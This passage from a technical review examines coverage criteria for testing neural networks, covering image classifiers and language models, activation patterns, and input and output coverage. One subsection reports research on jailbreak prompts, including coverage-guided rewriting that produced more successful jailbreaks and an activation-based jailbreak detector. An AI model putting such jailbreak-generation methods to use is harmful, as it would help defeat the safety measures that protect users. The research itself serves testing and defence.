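### Are several signals better than the best one?

The strongest reason to expect combining signals to help is that they respond to different things. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, surprise coverage followed the share of errors but not the number of classes, while neuron and top-k coverage did nearly the reverse. Combining two structural criteria is less promising because Dong and colleagues found that the coverage criteria they examined correlated with one another, and some criteria, such as boundary and strong activation coverage, overlap by definition.

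Yan and colleagues propose using the two kinds of signal in turn. A tester would first generate tests from one class at a time, guided by structural coverage, until the errors are varied enough, then use these tests as seeds and follow surprise coverage to find more errors. This order avoids weighing the two signals against each other, but the researchers did not try it. Their correlations also come from ready-made test suites, and Harel-Canada and colleagues show that a signal can behave differently once a generator optimizes for it.

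Harel-Canada and colleagues instead call for test generators that optimise for errors, natural images and an even spread of outputs together, and suggest multi-objective search as one way to do so. Unlike a mixture of structural criteria, these objectives correspond directly to what a tester wants from a test suite.

Combining signals that measure different things does not always find more faults. In the selection experiment by Byun and colleagues, combining uncertainty with coverage found fewer failures than uncertainty alone. Their filter required each image to raise coverage, and a design that accepted images for either high uncertainty or added coverage might have done better. The many-objective search described earlier combined signals during generation, but it only came close to the best single criterion, and its evaluation counted adversarial examples.

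None of these studies compares a combined signal with each of its components on natural failures under an equal budget. In 2025, Guo and colleagues still listed the link between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge, so the value of the components on their own is also unsettled.

A suitable experiment would run one fuzzer, with the same seeds and alterations, using surprise coverage, top-k coverage, both and neither. The run without coverage should keep random images at a similar rate to the other runs, because the number of images in the pool affects what the fuzzer finds. The alterations should imitate conditions the network will meet in use, such as fog or a dirty lens, and people should check that the altered images still match their labels.

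Each run should have the same computing time and produce the same number of tests for people to check. Both limits matter because surprise coverage takes longer to compute than top-k coverage, and paying people to check tests may cost more than computing either. Repeating the runs on several networks would show whether a difference is larger than chance variation.

The researchers should also count distinct faults instead of wrong answers. They could insert known faults into copies of a network, as Kim and colleagues did, and count how many faulty copies each test suite exposes. Inserted faults may differ from those that arise in training, so they could also retrain the network on each suite and check which failures disappear on a separate set of natural images.

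A combined guide should also be compared with splitting the budget between separate runs and pooling their tests. Suppose that surprise coverage exposes 60 faults in ten hours and top-k coverage exposes 50. In five hours each, they expose 45 and 40, with 15 faults in common, so the pooled tests expose 70. A combined guide that exposes 65 faults in ten hours would beat either signal alone but expose fewer faults than the separate runs.

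## Do these signals carry over to language models?

Almost all the experiments described so far used image classifiers. For language models, a tester has to redefine what counts as a neuron's activation, when a neuron is "on" and what makes an answer wrong. Coverage scores in these models do differ between some kinds of text, but they seem to depend more on how unfamiliar the text is than on whether the model makes a mistake.

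### What changes in a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. It consists of a stack of blocks, each with two main layers. The attention layer lets each token take in information from other tokens. The feed-forward layer then processes each token separately, much like the hidden layers described earlier. Attention weights control how much token i takes from token j:

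weight(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ_m exp(s(i, m))

Here s(i, j) is a score the layer computes from the vectors of tokens i and j, and the sum runs over all tokens that token i can draw on. For example, in "the film was not good", "good" might draw heavily on "not".

These weights are always above 0, so with a threshold of 0, a single text would cover all the weights it uses. They also add up to 1, so the average weight is 0.1 if a token draws on ten tokens and 0.01 if it draws on a hundred. A higher threshold therefore makes coverage depend on the length of the text.

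Many transformers also replace ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU, which turns an input of −1 into about −0.16 instead of 0. Neurons then have no natural "off" state, so the tester has to choose a threshold for counting them as active. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a neuron coverage threshold of 0.1 for its smallest model and 50 for its largest.

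The number of tokens varies from text to text, so each neuron produces a varying number of activations. Suppose a neuron has the activations 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 on three successive tokens and the threshold is 0.5. Whether the neuron counts as covered depends on the method:

- Ren and colleagues average over the tokens of the input. The average is 0.4, so the neuron is not covered.
- Zhou and colleagues mainly use the last token of the prompt. Its activation is 0.2, so the neuron is not covered.
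- Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LeCov*, look at each step as the model generates its answer. One of their criteria requires a single activation above the threshold, which this neuron has. Another requires several.
- Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, treat each position in the text as a separate target. The neuron has a high activation at the second position only.

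The last method can count activations as new coverage just because words have changed position. For example, adding "Well," to the start of a sentence shifts every later word.

Free-text answers also complicate the oracle. A model can phrase a correct answer in many ways, so a changed answer is not necessarily an error. Xie and colleagues use two other language models as judges, one for untruthful answers and one for toxic ones. Any mistake by a judge causes a false alarm or a missed fault.

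### Covering words and the links between them

Sekhon and colleagues developed MNCOVER (mask neuron coverage) for models that classify text. It divides the range of each number in the token vectors, and of each attention weight, into bins, as k-multisection coverage does. Without the mask, the score is

coverage = (covered word bins + λ × covered attention bins) / (all word bins + λ × all attention bins)

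This is a weighted sum of two signals, where λ is the weight on attention. For BERT (110 million parameters) and texts of up to 128 tokens, the paper's formulas give about 1.3 million numbers in the token vectors and 2.4 million attention weights, each with several bins.

The mask reduces this load by excluding words and word pairs that matter little for the task. Sekhon and colleagues learn the mask by adding a layer after the model's word vectors, leaving the model itself unchanged. They train this layer to block words and links between words while keeping the model's predictions the same. For judging the tone of a review, the mask would probably keep "exceptional" and block "the". Only unmasked bins can count as covered, but the total also includes masked bins, so the score cannot reach 100%.

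In the main experiment, MNCOVER filtered tests from CheckList, a tool that generates many sentences from templates and pairs them with the expected model behavior. For example, one template adds typing errors, which should not change the predicted tone. The researchers started with up to 1,500 tests of each type and discarded those that added too little coverage. On average, this removed about 64% of the tests for BERT and 63% for RoBERTa, a related model.

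Sekhon and colleagues report that filtering raised the share of failing tests by 13.8 percentage points for BERT and 7.3 for RoBERTa. But these figures use the best of ten cut-offs for each type of test, and a tester could not know in advance which cut-off would be best. Averaged over the cut-offs, the share rose by 1.6 points for BERT and fell by 1.9 for RoBERTa. Without the mask, the same filter raised the share by 1.1 points for BERT and lowered it by 1.1 for RoBERTa, so the mask made little difference.

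A filter can also raise the failure rate while discarding many of the failing tests. If 10% of 1,500 tests fail, there are 150 failures. A filter that removes 64% of the tests and raises the failure rate to 11.6% leaves about 63.

The group also used MNCOVER to choose altered sentences for retraining. Accuracy on film reviews rose from 90.22% to 90.41%, compared with 90.45% for the same number of randomly chosen sentences. On pairs of questions, accuracy was 91.03% with MNCOVER and 90.96% with random selection. As with the retraining experiments on images, choosing by coverage was not meaningfully better than choosing at random.

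### Attention, neurons and uncertainty

*LeCov* defines nine criteria for models that generate text. Four describe the output of each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer. Because this output is a vector, Xie and colleagues summarise it by the mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how heavy their extremes are), and divide the range of that summary into sections. Three count neurons that are highly active at one step, highly active at several steps, or among the top k in their layer. The last two measure the model's uncertainty about the next token, by entropy or by likelihood, and divide the range of that measure into sections.

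The researchers tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna, a related chat model, on three sets of factual questions and one set of prompts that can lead to toxic text. Coverage rose as they drew starting questions from more categories. On the smaller Llama-2, top-k coverage was 18.8% with one category and 32.1% with all of them.

They next ranked prompts by coverage to find those most likely to cause failures, and scored each ranking by its mean absolute error (lower is better). The best criterion varied with the model and question set. For Vicuna on one set of questions, repeated high activity scored 0.48 and random choice about 0.56, while both uncertainty criteria scored about 0.67. For the smaller Llama-2 on another set, likelihood had the lowest error, 0.41. A tester who picked one criterion in advance could therefore do worse than choosing at random.

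Xie and colleagues also used the criteria to guide a fuzzer that replaced, deleted, inserted or swapped words in prompts. On average across the four datasets, 76% of the guided tests caused failures in the smaller Llama-2, compared with 57% for the baselines. For Vicuna, the figures were 49% and 43%. One baseline used the same fuzzer but kept prompts at random, a kind of control that many image studies lack. On one set of questions, 60% of this baseline's tests caused failures, compared with 86% when the fuzzer was guided by single moments of high activity.

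That success is puzzling because the same criterion had already reached 99.6% in the experiment with question categories, on a different dataset, which leaves little room for new tests to increase coverage. Some failures may also occur because altering a question changed its meaning. Ren and colleagues reject word swaps because they can change a sentence's meaning completely, as when "a man with a telescope" becomes "a telescope with a man". A model may give a fair answer to the altered question and still fail the test.

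### Harmful prompts

Zhou and colleagues studied jailbreak prompts, which people write to get harmful answers that a model is meant to refuse. They used OPT with 125 million parameters, Llama-2 with 7 billion, Pythia with 12 billion and Gemma 2 with 27 billion. They started with 1,500 ordinary prompts and measured how coverage changed when they replaced 500 of them, which kept the suite the same size. The table shows the relative change in neuron coverage, averaged over the four models.

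| Replacement for 500 ordinary prompts | Attention layers | Feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of other prompts in the suite | −4.0% | −3.6% |
| Plain harmful requests | −0.1% | −1.2% |
| Jailbreak prompts | +10.7% | −0.5% |

In the attention layers, neuron coverage separated jailbreak prompts from both paraphrases and plain harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts differed most clearly from paraphrases at the last token of the prompt. In the three larger models, this difference shrank as the model generated its answer, which casts some doubt on measuring activity at every step, as *LeCov* does.

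Other criteria were less useful. With 1,500 ordinary prompts, the attention layers of OPT and Llama-2 each produced 1,500 different top-1 patterns, so every prompt counted as new, as almost every photograph did in large image classifiers.

The higher coverage does not show that the signal detects a model's failure. Pythia had no safety training, so it had no learned refusals for a jailbreak prompt to overcome. Yet coverage of its attention layers rose by 18.0%, more than in any other model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual wording and more varied outputs may contribute to the increase. Harmless prompts with similarly unusual wording would have been a useful control.

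The group also trained a detector on the number of active neurons in each attention layer, using 2,500 ordinary and 2,500 jailbreak prompts. Its average accuracy over three models was 93.6%, and it recognised most jailbreak prompts from sources outside its training data. However, on a separate set of ordinary questions, it raised false alarms for 8.6% with Llama-2 and 17.9% with Pythia. The detector also uses activations rather than coverage, since it classifies each prompt on its own, regardless of what earlier tests have exercised.

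In a small trial on Llama-2, Zhou and colleagues used neuron coverage to choose which prompts another model would rewrite further. In the fifth round, 32 prompts succeeded with coverage guidance and 12 with random selection. The trial started from only five prompts, so it is weak evidence that the advantage would hold elsewhere.

### Errors or merely new text?

Ren and colleagues provide a better control for the effect of unfamiliar text. They started with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and added 5,000 altered versions. In one condition, every alteration changed the model's answer, while in the other, similar alterations left it unchanged. If coverage responds to errors, it should rise more in the first condition.

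Coverage rose only slightly more with errors than with harmless changes. In the models that only generate text, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with errors and 21.6 with harmless changes. Ren and colleagues put the average difference across criteria and models at 0.32 points. The difference was statistically significant for several criteria, including strong activation coverage, but too small to help a tester judge a test suite. Causality-aware coverage showed a larger relative difference, rising by 0.6 points with errors and 0.1 with harmless changes in the models that only generate text.

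The criteria were better at detecting variety. On Llama-2, doubling the number of texts from one class from 2,500 to 5,000 raised boundary coverage only from 31.3% to 32.7%, while 5,000 texts from two classes gave 45.0%. The expected order held in 30 of 33 such comparisons. This agrees with Yan and colleagues' results for image classifiers.

### Three signals in one text fuzzer

Ren and colleagues also compared a combined signal with each of its components. Their fuzzer started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 new ones by changing tenses, repeating words or substituting synonyms. In the combined run, it kept any text that raised neuron, boundary or strong activation coverage. For classification, they counted texts that changed the model's answer. For translation and summarisation, they measured the fall in BLEU, a score for how closely the output's wording matches a reference text.

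| Signal | Changed answers out of 10,000 | Time for classification | Fall in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 1,589 | not given | 7.1% |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s | 7.6% |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 s | 7.9% |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 s | 7.6% |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s | 10.7% |

This is direct evidence that a combined signal can guide generation better than its best component for the same number of tests. Ren and colleagues attribute the gain to complementary signals, but the combination effectively contains only two, because any text that raises strong activation coverage also raises boundary coverage. The gain must come from adding neuron coverage, which on its own found only 15 more errors than random alteration.

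A simpler explanation is that the combined fuzzer keeps more texts and alters them again. Each round can take a text further from its original, which makes a changed answer more likely. The random baseline alters the initial texts, so it doesn't control for this effect.

Boundary coverage may do better than the combination when time is limited. If the listed times cover the whole run, it found about 16 errors per second, compared with about 8 for the combination. The BLEU results are even harder to interpret, because a changed sentence may need a different translation.

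### Learned features as units

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so some researchers describe the model's activity using learned features instead. One way to learn these features is with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any given text. The rest are at zero, which restores the clear "off" state that smooth activation functions lack.

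*Less is Enough* (2026) defines coverage over such features to create varied data for language models. The measure records whether the generated data activate each feature relevant to a task. The paper proves that this record is exact, whereas groups of similar activations give only an approximation. The record is exact because coverage is defined by the features, and the proof does not establish that covering more features exposes more faults.

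The list of features can also be incomplete. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that autoencoders are less reliable at recovering concepts that are rare or absent in the activations used for training. A test suite could therefore cover every listed feature but never test a rare concept on which the model fails.

### The size of the tested models

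Results from these studies may not hold for much larger models. The largest model they tested, Gemma 2, has 27 billion parameters, while the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion. Developers of leading commercial models often do not disclose the models' sizes.

Zhou and colleagues excluded k-multisection, boundary and surprise coverage because all three use the training data as a reference, and storing its activations would have taken too much space. The internal activations for 8,000 prompts, which they estimated to be 0.0002% of the training data, took up 5.2 terabytes. Ren and colleagues could use k-multisection and boundary coverage because they had fine-tuned their models on much smaller datasets for particular tasks. Each neuron's activation range came from those datasets, so an activation outside that range may still have been common in the model's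 original training.

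## Could any combination capture a network's decision logic?

Full coverage cannot show that a network decides correctly, whichever signals a tester combines, because coverage is computed from the network's behaviour without reference to the correct outputs. Whether coverage can capture how the network decides depends on what "decision logic" means. Some researchers define it as the set of linear functions that a ReLU network computes on different parts of its input space. Others look for it in the neurons that contribute most to an answer, in causal links between neurons, or in the network's behaviour on meaningful inputs.

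### One linear function per activation pattern

An activation pattern records which neurons are on and which are off for an input. Given the pattern, each ReLU either passes on its sum unchanged or outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to a single linear function. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. The small network has three:

| Region | Hidden neurons on | Function |
|---|---|---|
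| x1 exceeds x2 by more than 0.1 | h1 | z = x1 − x2 − 0.5 |
| x2 exceeds x1 by more than 0.1 | h2 | z = x2 − x1 − 0.5 |
| x1 and x2 are at most 0.1 apart | none | z = −0.4 |

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, use "activation region" for a set of inputs that share an activation pattern and "linear region" for a connected area where the network computes one linear function. A linear region can span several activation patterns. For example, if every neuron in a later layer is off, the pattern in the earlier layers makes no difference to the output. Hanin and Rolnick show that this is unusual, so the numbers of activation regions and linear regions are normally close.

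*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likens activation patterns to the execution paths of a program. In the slides for a talk titled *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Xiaowei Huang, a co-author of Sun's paper of the same name, writes that going through all the patterns would amount to formal verification, a mathematical proof that the network meets a stated requirement. But one test per pattern is not enough for a proof, because other inputs with the same pattern may still violate the requirement, just as a program path that works for one input may fail for another. A verifier has to solve the linear inequalities for each region of inputs that share a pattern to find out whether any of them violates the requirement.

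### How many patterns occur?

A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2^n on/off patterns. For 52 neurons, this is about 4.5 × 10^15, which would take 143 years to cover at a million tests per second, even if every test produced a new pattern. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) gives the example of a single layer of 256 neurons, which has 2^256 patterns, and instead uses the on/off combinations of pairs or triples of neurons. Pairs in that layer give 130,560 targets. Sun and colleagues cite a proof that covering every pattern is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases.

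Many of these patterns never occur. Hanin and Rolnick studied how many regions a network typically has when its weights and biases are random. If the network has n neurons and d inputs, and n is at least d, the average number of regions per unit volume of input space is at most

(T × n)^d / d!

where T is a constant that depends on the sizes of the gradients and the spread of the biases. The number of layers does not appear in the formula. The reason is easiest to see along a straight line through the input space. A neuron creates many regions on the line only if its sum crosses zero many times, which would require large or finely coordinated swings. Typical neurons cross only a few times, so the line passes through roughly n regions and a plane contains roughly n²/2.

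Experiments supported this estimate. A network with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons could in theory have 2^96 patterns, or about 8 × 10^28, but the estimate is 96²/2 = 4,608. Hanin and Rolnick trained such networks to memorise random labels for random points, a task where extra regions should help. The number of regions rose during training but stayed within a small multiple of 4,608. They also counted regions in digit classifiers, on planes through the space of images, and the number changed little during training.

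These results are less helpful for testing image classifiers than the paper's title suggests. With two inputs, 52 neurons would give about 1,350 regions. But a small digit image has 784 pixels, and when a network has fewer neurons than inputs, the upper limit is again 2^n. If the 52 neurons form a single hidden layer with random weights, all 4.5 × 10^15 patterns occur somewhere in the 784-dimensional space, though most may require impossible pixel values or images that look nothing like a digit.

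A tester mainly needs the patterns that realistic images produce. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) estimates them for a digit classifier with 48 hidden neurons, which allow up to 2.8 × 10^14 patterns. The method describes the training images of each digit by a normal distribution and lists the patterns that are most probable under that distribution. The paper measures how many test images produce a pattern on the list. A looser threshold gives a longer list, which covers more of the images. Such a list could give testers a manageable set of targets, but it favours common patterns, and rare ones may need testing most.

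### Every pattern visited, and still a fault

Suppose the small network should output "different" when its inputs differ by more than 0.4. It actually does so only when they differ by more than 0.5, so it is wrong whenever the difference is above 0.4 but no more than 0.5.

| Test | Hidden neurons on | z | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | h1 | 0.5 | different | different |
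| (0, 1) | h2 | 0.5 | different | different |
| (0, 0) | none | −0.4 | same | same |
| (0.3, 0) | h1 | −0.2 | same | same |
| (0.45, 0) | h1 | −0.05 | same | different |

The first four tests pass. They cover every possible hidden pattern and produce both answers in the region where h1 is on. Only the fifth test reveals the fault, and it adds no new pattern.

The first four tests would also pass if the correct threshold were 0.3, 0.9 or anything in between. Their coverage would be the same in each case, because the tester computes it from the network, not from the correct rule. Further tests can narrow this range, but no finite number of tests can reduce it to a single threshold. Adding coverage criteria changes which inputs are tested but doesn't remove this limit.

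A tester who can read z could recover the network's logic completely in this example. Three tests in one region, but not on one line, determine that region's linear function. In the region where h1 is on, (1, 0), (0.3, 0) and (1, 0.5) give z the values 0.5, −0.2 and 0, and the only linear function that fits is z = x1 − x2 − 0.5. The tester can then find the fault by comparing this formula with the correct rule, without running any test between 0.4 and 0.5.

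For digit images, the same method needs 785 tests per region, or up to 3.5 × 10^18 tests for 52 neurons. The tester would also need the correct rule as a formula, but nobody has one for recognising digits, which is why developers train a network to do it.

### Critical paths and causal links

According to *NPC*, a coarse criterion misses some of the decision logic, while a fine one requires a huge number of inputs, many of which trigger nearly the same logic. Grouping the critical decision paths of the training inputs is meant to avoid both problems. *NPC* compares the neurons on a path to a program's control flow and their activations to its data flow.

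However, a critical path doesn't determine the network's function the way an activation pattern does, because neurons off the path still contribute to the sums. Full path coverage would show that the tests had reached every listed degree of similarity to the training paths, but not that the network is right along any path. In the small network, h1 is the only active hidden neuron for both (0.3, 0) and (0.45, 0), so the two inputs share a path, but the network is right on one and wrong on the other. The activation-based version of the criterion could separate them if its buckets were narrow enough.

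Causal links describe how changing one neuron affects another. Sun and colleagues present their sign and value criteria as the first to capture causal relations in a network, and causality-aware coverage tests such links more directly. Suppose a tester confirmed every link in the small network and measured its strength. Raising h1 or h2 by 0.1 raises z by 0.1. A network that follows the correct rule would have z = h1 + h2 − 0.3, with the same links and strengths. The fault is in the bias, so full causal coverage would miss it, although it would detect a missing connection between h2 and z.

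### Finding untested behaviour

Defenders of coverage can reply that the example above is no objection, because coverage was never supposed to prove correctness. Nobody expects statement coverage to prove a program correct either. Byun and colleagues describe coverage criteria as a proxy for the completeness of testing, which can help testers avoid duplicates and exercise the whole range of a system's behaviour.

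This more modest aim still needs evidence. Byun and colleagues ask what an uncovered neuron means and what a tester should do about it. A programmer can read an uncovered line of code and write a test for it. An uncovered neuron or pattern gives a tester no such guidance, so researchers would first have to show that realistic inputs can reach it.

They would also have to show that inputs covering the same target tend to pass or fail together. Otherwise, one passing test is little evidence about the rest. Suppose x1 and x2 are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct threshold is again 0.4. About 14% of the inputs in h1's region then get the wrong answer, so a single random test there has an 86% chance of missing the fault. Researchers could check this in real networks by comparing how often two inputs that cover the same target pass or fail together with how often two randomly chosen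 inputs do.

Finally, tests aimed at uncovered targets should reveal more faults than the same number of ordinary tests, but they may not, even when every target is reachable. In the small network, three tests, one drawn at random from each of the three regions, have a 25% chance of exposing the fault, while three drawn at random from all inputs have a 30% chance. Pattern coverage does worse because it puts a third of the tests in the region where both neurons are off, and the network makes no mistakes there.

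### Covering the inputs

In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) propose covering the features of realistic inputs, such as the size, position and orientation of a vehicle, instead of the tested network's internals. Like the manifold coverage of Byun and colleagues, their method uses an autoencoder, trained on the same data as the tested network, to summarise each image in a few numbers. Their autoencoder is variational, so its training pushes each number towards a standard normal distribution.

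The autoencoder produced six numbers for each 4,096-pixel image in a dataset of simple shapes. Five corresponded to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. The method leaves out the sixth because it hardly depended on the image.

Before measuring coverage, a detector removes test images that are too unlike the training data. The method then divides the range of each remaining number into intervals of equal probability and looks at three numbers at a time:

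coverage = three-way combinations of intervals found in the tests / all feasible three-way combinations

Limiting combinations to three numbers keeps the total manageable. Five numbers with ten intervals each give 10,000 three-way combinations, before any infeasible ones are excluded, and each image covers ten of them. One autoencoder for CIFAR-10 has 63 useful numbers. With 20 intervals each, they give about 318 million three-way combinations, compared with 10^82 combinations of all 63.

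Unlike DeepCT, this method can estimate which combinations are feasible. In a normal distribution with many dimensions, almost all points lie in a shell around the centre. The method excludes combinations that fall entirely outside the shell containing 99.99% of the probability and uses a solver to count the rest. These combinations are feasible according to the autoencoder, but some may not correspond to a recognisable image.

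To separate variety from suite size, Dola and colleagues added to a test suite either images with a feature value it lacked, such as a new shape, or nine times as many images with values it already had. They conclude that their measure, input distribution coverage, reflects the variety of features. They also report that suites with higher coverage contained more tests that revealed faults, and that the measure was more sensitive than internal criteria to tests from three existing generators. *TEASMA* (2023), a method for judging whether a test suite is adequate, describes input distribution coverage as the state of the art.

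The score depends on several choices, however, so a score of 80% has no fixed meaning. Dola and colleagues tried between 5 and 25 intervals and chose 20, which kept the coverage of the standard test sets below 80% and left room for improvement. They also criticise an early version of manifold coverage because covering complete combinations is intractable. This is true with 63 numbers, but Byun and colleagues used only seven, which gave fewer than 300,000 combinations.

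In the small network, the number of intervals determines whether full input coverage must expose the fault. If the tester divides x1 and x2 into ten intervals each, every one of the 100 combinations contains some inputs that the network gets right, so a suite can cover them all and miss the fault. With 20 intervals each, some combinations lie entirely within the faulty band, so any suite that covers all 400 must include a failing test. For example, if x1 is between 0.45 and 0.5 and x2 is below 0.05, the difference is always between 0.4 and 0.5.

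The same autoencoder can also generate tests. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) describes CIT4DNN, which lists combinations of intervals that together cover every feasible three-way combination and then turns them into images, so the tests reach 100% coverage by design. A tester can restrict them to the outer part of the distribution to get rare images. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) report that these tests have more varied features than those of existing methods and are better at finding rare inputs that cause errors.

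Input coverage figures stay valid after retraining, which is useful because, as Byun and colleagues note, developers may retrain a network hundreds of times while tuning it. But input coverage gives the same score to a sound network and a broken one. Its features also come from the training data, so if no training image shows a road in snow, nothing trains the autoencoder to represent snow, and the detector may discard snowy test images as invalid.

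### Covering the outputs

*Robust Black-box Testing of Deep Neural Networks using Co-Domain Coverage* (Gupta, Saha and Rai, 2024) measures how widely a network's outputs vary. It uses a grid with a row for each class and a column for each range of confidence, the probability that the network assigns to its chosen class. If the grid has ten columns and the network classifies a ship as a truck with a probability of 0.689, the image belongs in the "truck" row and the column for 0.6 to 0.7. Co-domain coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test.

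With ten classes, the most probable class always has a probability of at least 0.1, so no input can fill the cells below that value. Testers can identify these cells in advance and leave them out of the total.

CoDoFuzz, the fuzzer that uses this criterion, keeps an altered image if its cell holds fewer than ten images. Gupta and colleagues compared it with ten internal criteria, using 1,000 seeds and up to 10,000 rounds or six hours. The table gives averages over five runs. A "kind of error" is a pair of classes, such as a ship classified as a truck.

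| Dataset | Wrong answers: CoDoFuzz | Wrong answers: best internal criterion | Kinds of error: CoDoFuzz | Kinds of error: best internal criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,487 | 842 | 57 | 50 |
| Clothing | 2,384 | 2,227 | 55 | 51 |
| House numbers | 2,425 | 1,992 | 72 | 66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,496 | 1,756 | 83 | 84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,704 | 2,762 | 1,059 | 891 |
| ImageNet | 5,206 | 3,143 | 1,660 | 1,119 |

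The combination consistently found the most wrong answers, and no single internal criterion came second on every dataset. The paper also claims that the combination found the most kinds of error on all six datasets, but TensorFuzz's distance rule found one more kind on CIFAR-10.

Gupta and colleagues included no random baseline and didn't report how many images each fuzzer kept, so part of the lead may reflect larger test suites. Low confidence is another likely explanation. Most ordinary images get confident answers, so the high-confidence cells fill up early. After that, the fuzzer mainly keeps images that the network classifies with low confidence, and the network gets those wrong more often. A fuzzer that selected images only for low confidence might do as well, but Gupta and colleagues did not test one.

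Retraining on images generated by CoDoFuzz helped about as much as retraining on images from the distance rule. Accuracy on randomly altered CIFAR-10 images rose from 91.71% to 93.70% with CoDoFuzz and to 93.76% with the distance rule.

The width of the columns matters too. Suppose the small network turns z into a probability for "different" with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and that x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1. With ten columns, only three cells are reachable, and (0, 0), (0.7, 0) and (1, 0) fill them without exposing the fault. With 100 columns, one cell covers the answer "same" with a probability between 0.51 and 0.52. Only inputs whose x1 and x2 differ by 0.42 to 0.46 belong there, and the network gets all of them wrong. Narrower columns help here because the fault lies next to the point where the network changes its answer. Confident errors are harder to find, because they may fall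 into cells that correct answers have already filled.

### Joining internal and external signals

Input coverage can find faults that no internal signal can reveal. Suppose x1 and x2 are sensor readings and a reading of 1 means that the sensor is broken, so the correct output for (1, 1) is "different". The network computes the same sums and activations for (1, 1) as for (0, 0) and outputs "same" for both, so no combination of internal and output signals can distinguish the two inputs. This also applies to the criterion by Yuan and colleagues, which uses only the distribution of activations. Input coverage can distinguish the inputs because it treats them as different combinations of values.

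Internal coverage can reveal faults that input coverage misses. Under the original rule, suppose the network has a third hidden neuron that training should not have produced:

h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.98)

z = h1 + h2 + 100 × h3 − 0.4

The new neuron, h3, fires only when both readings are close to 1. On (1, 1), it raises z to 1.6, and the network wrongly answers "different". With 10 or 20 intervals per input, the test (0.96, 0.96) covers the combination of the two highest intervals without activating h3, and the network answers correctly. Neuron coverage would show that h3 has never fired, and a gradient search could then find an input that activates it.

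There is therefore a good argument for using both kinds of signal. Dola et al. and Byun et al. both describe them as complementary, as they are in conventional software testing. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* proposes one metric for scenarios defined by operating conditions and another for combinations of neurons.

The simplest way to join the signals is to keep two lists of targets and accept a test that covers something new on either. A stricter tester might require every combination of features to occur with every combination of neurons, but then the two target counts multiply. Six features with 20 intervals each give 160,000 three-way combinations. Matching each of these with each of the 130,560 pair targets of a 256-neuron layer gives about 21 billion joint targets, many of them impossible.

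Another option is to use the input model as a filter. In her thesis, Dola adds a variational autoencoder to DeepXplore so that it generates valid images while increasing neuron coverage. This stops invalid images from inflating the score, but the filter can also hide faults. If the training data for the network with h3 contained no readings above 0.95, the filter might reject (1, 1), the input that neuron coverage had led the tester to. The tester would then need information beyond the network and its training data to determine whether such readings can occur in use.
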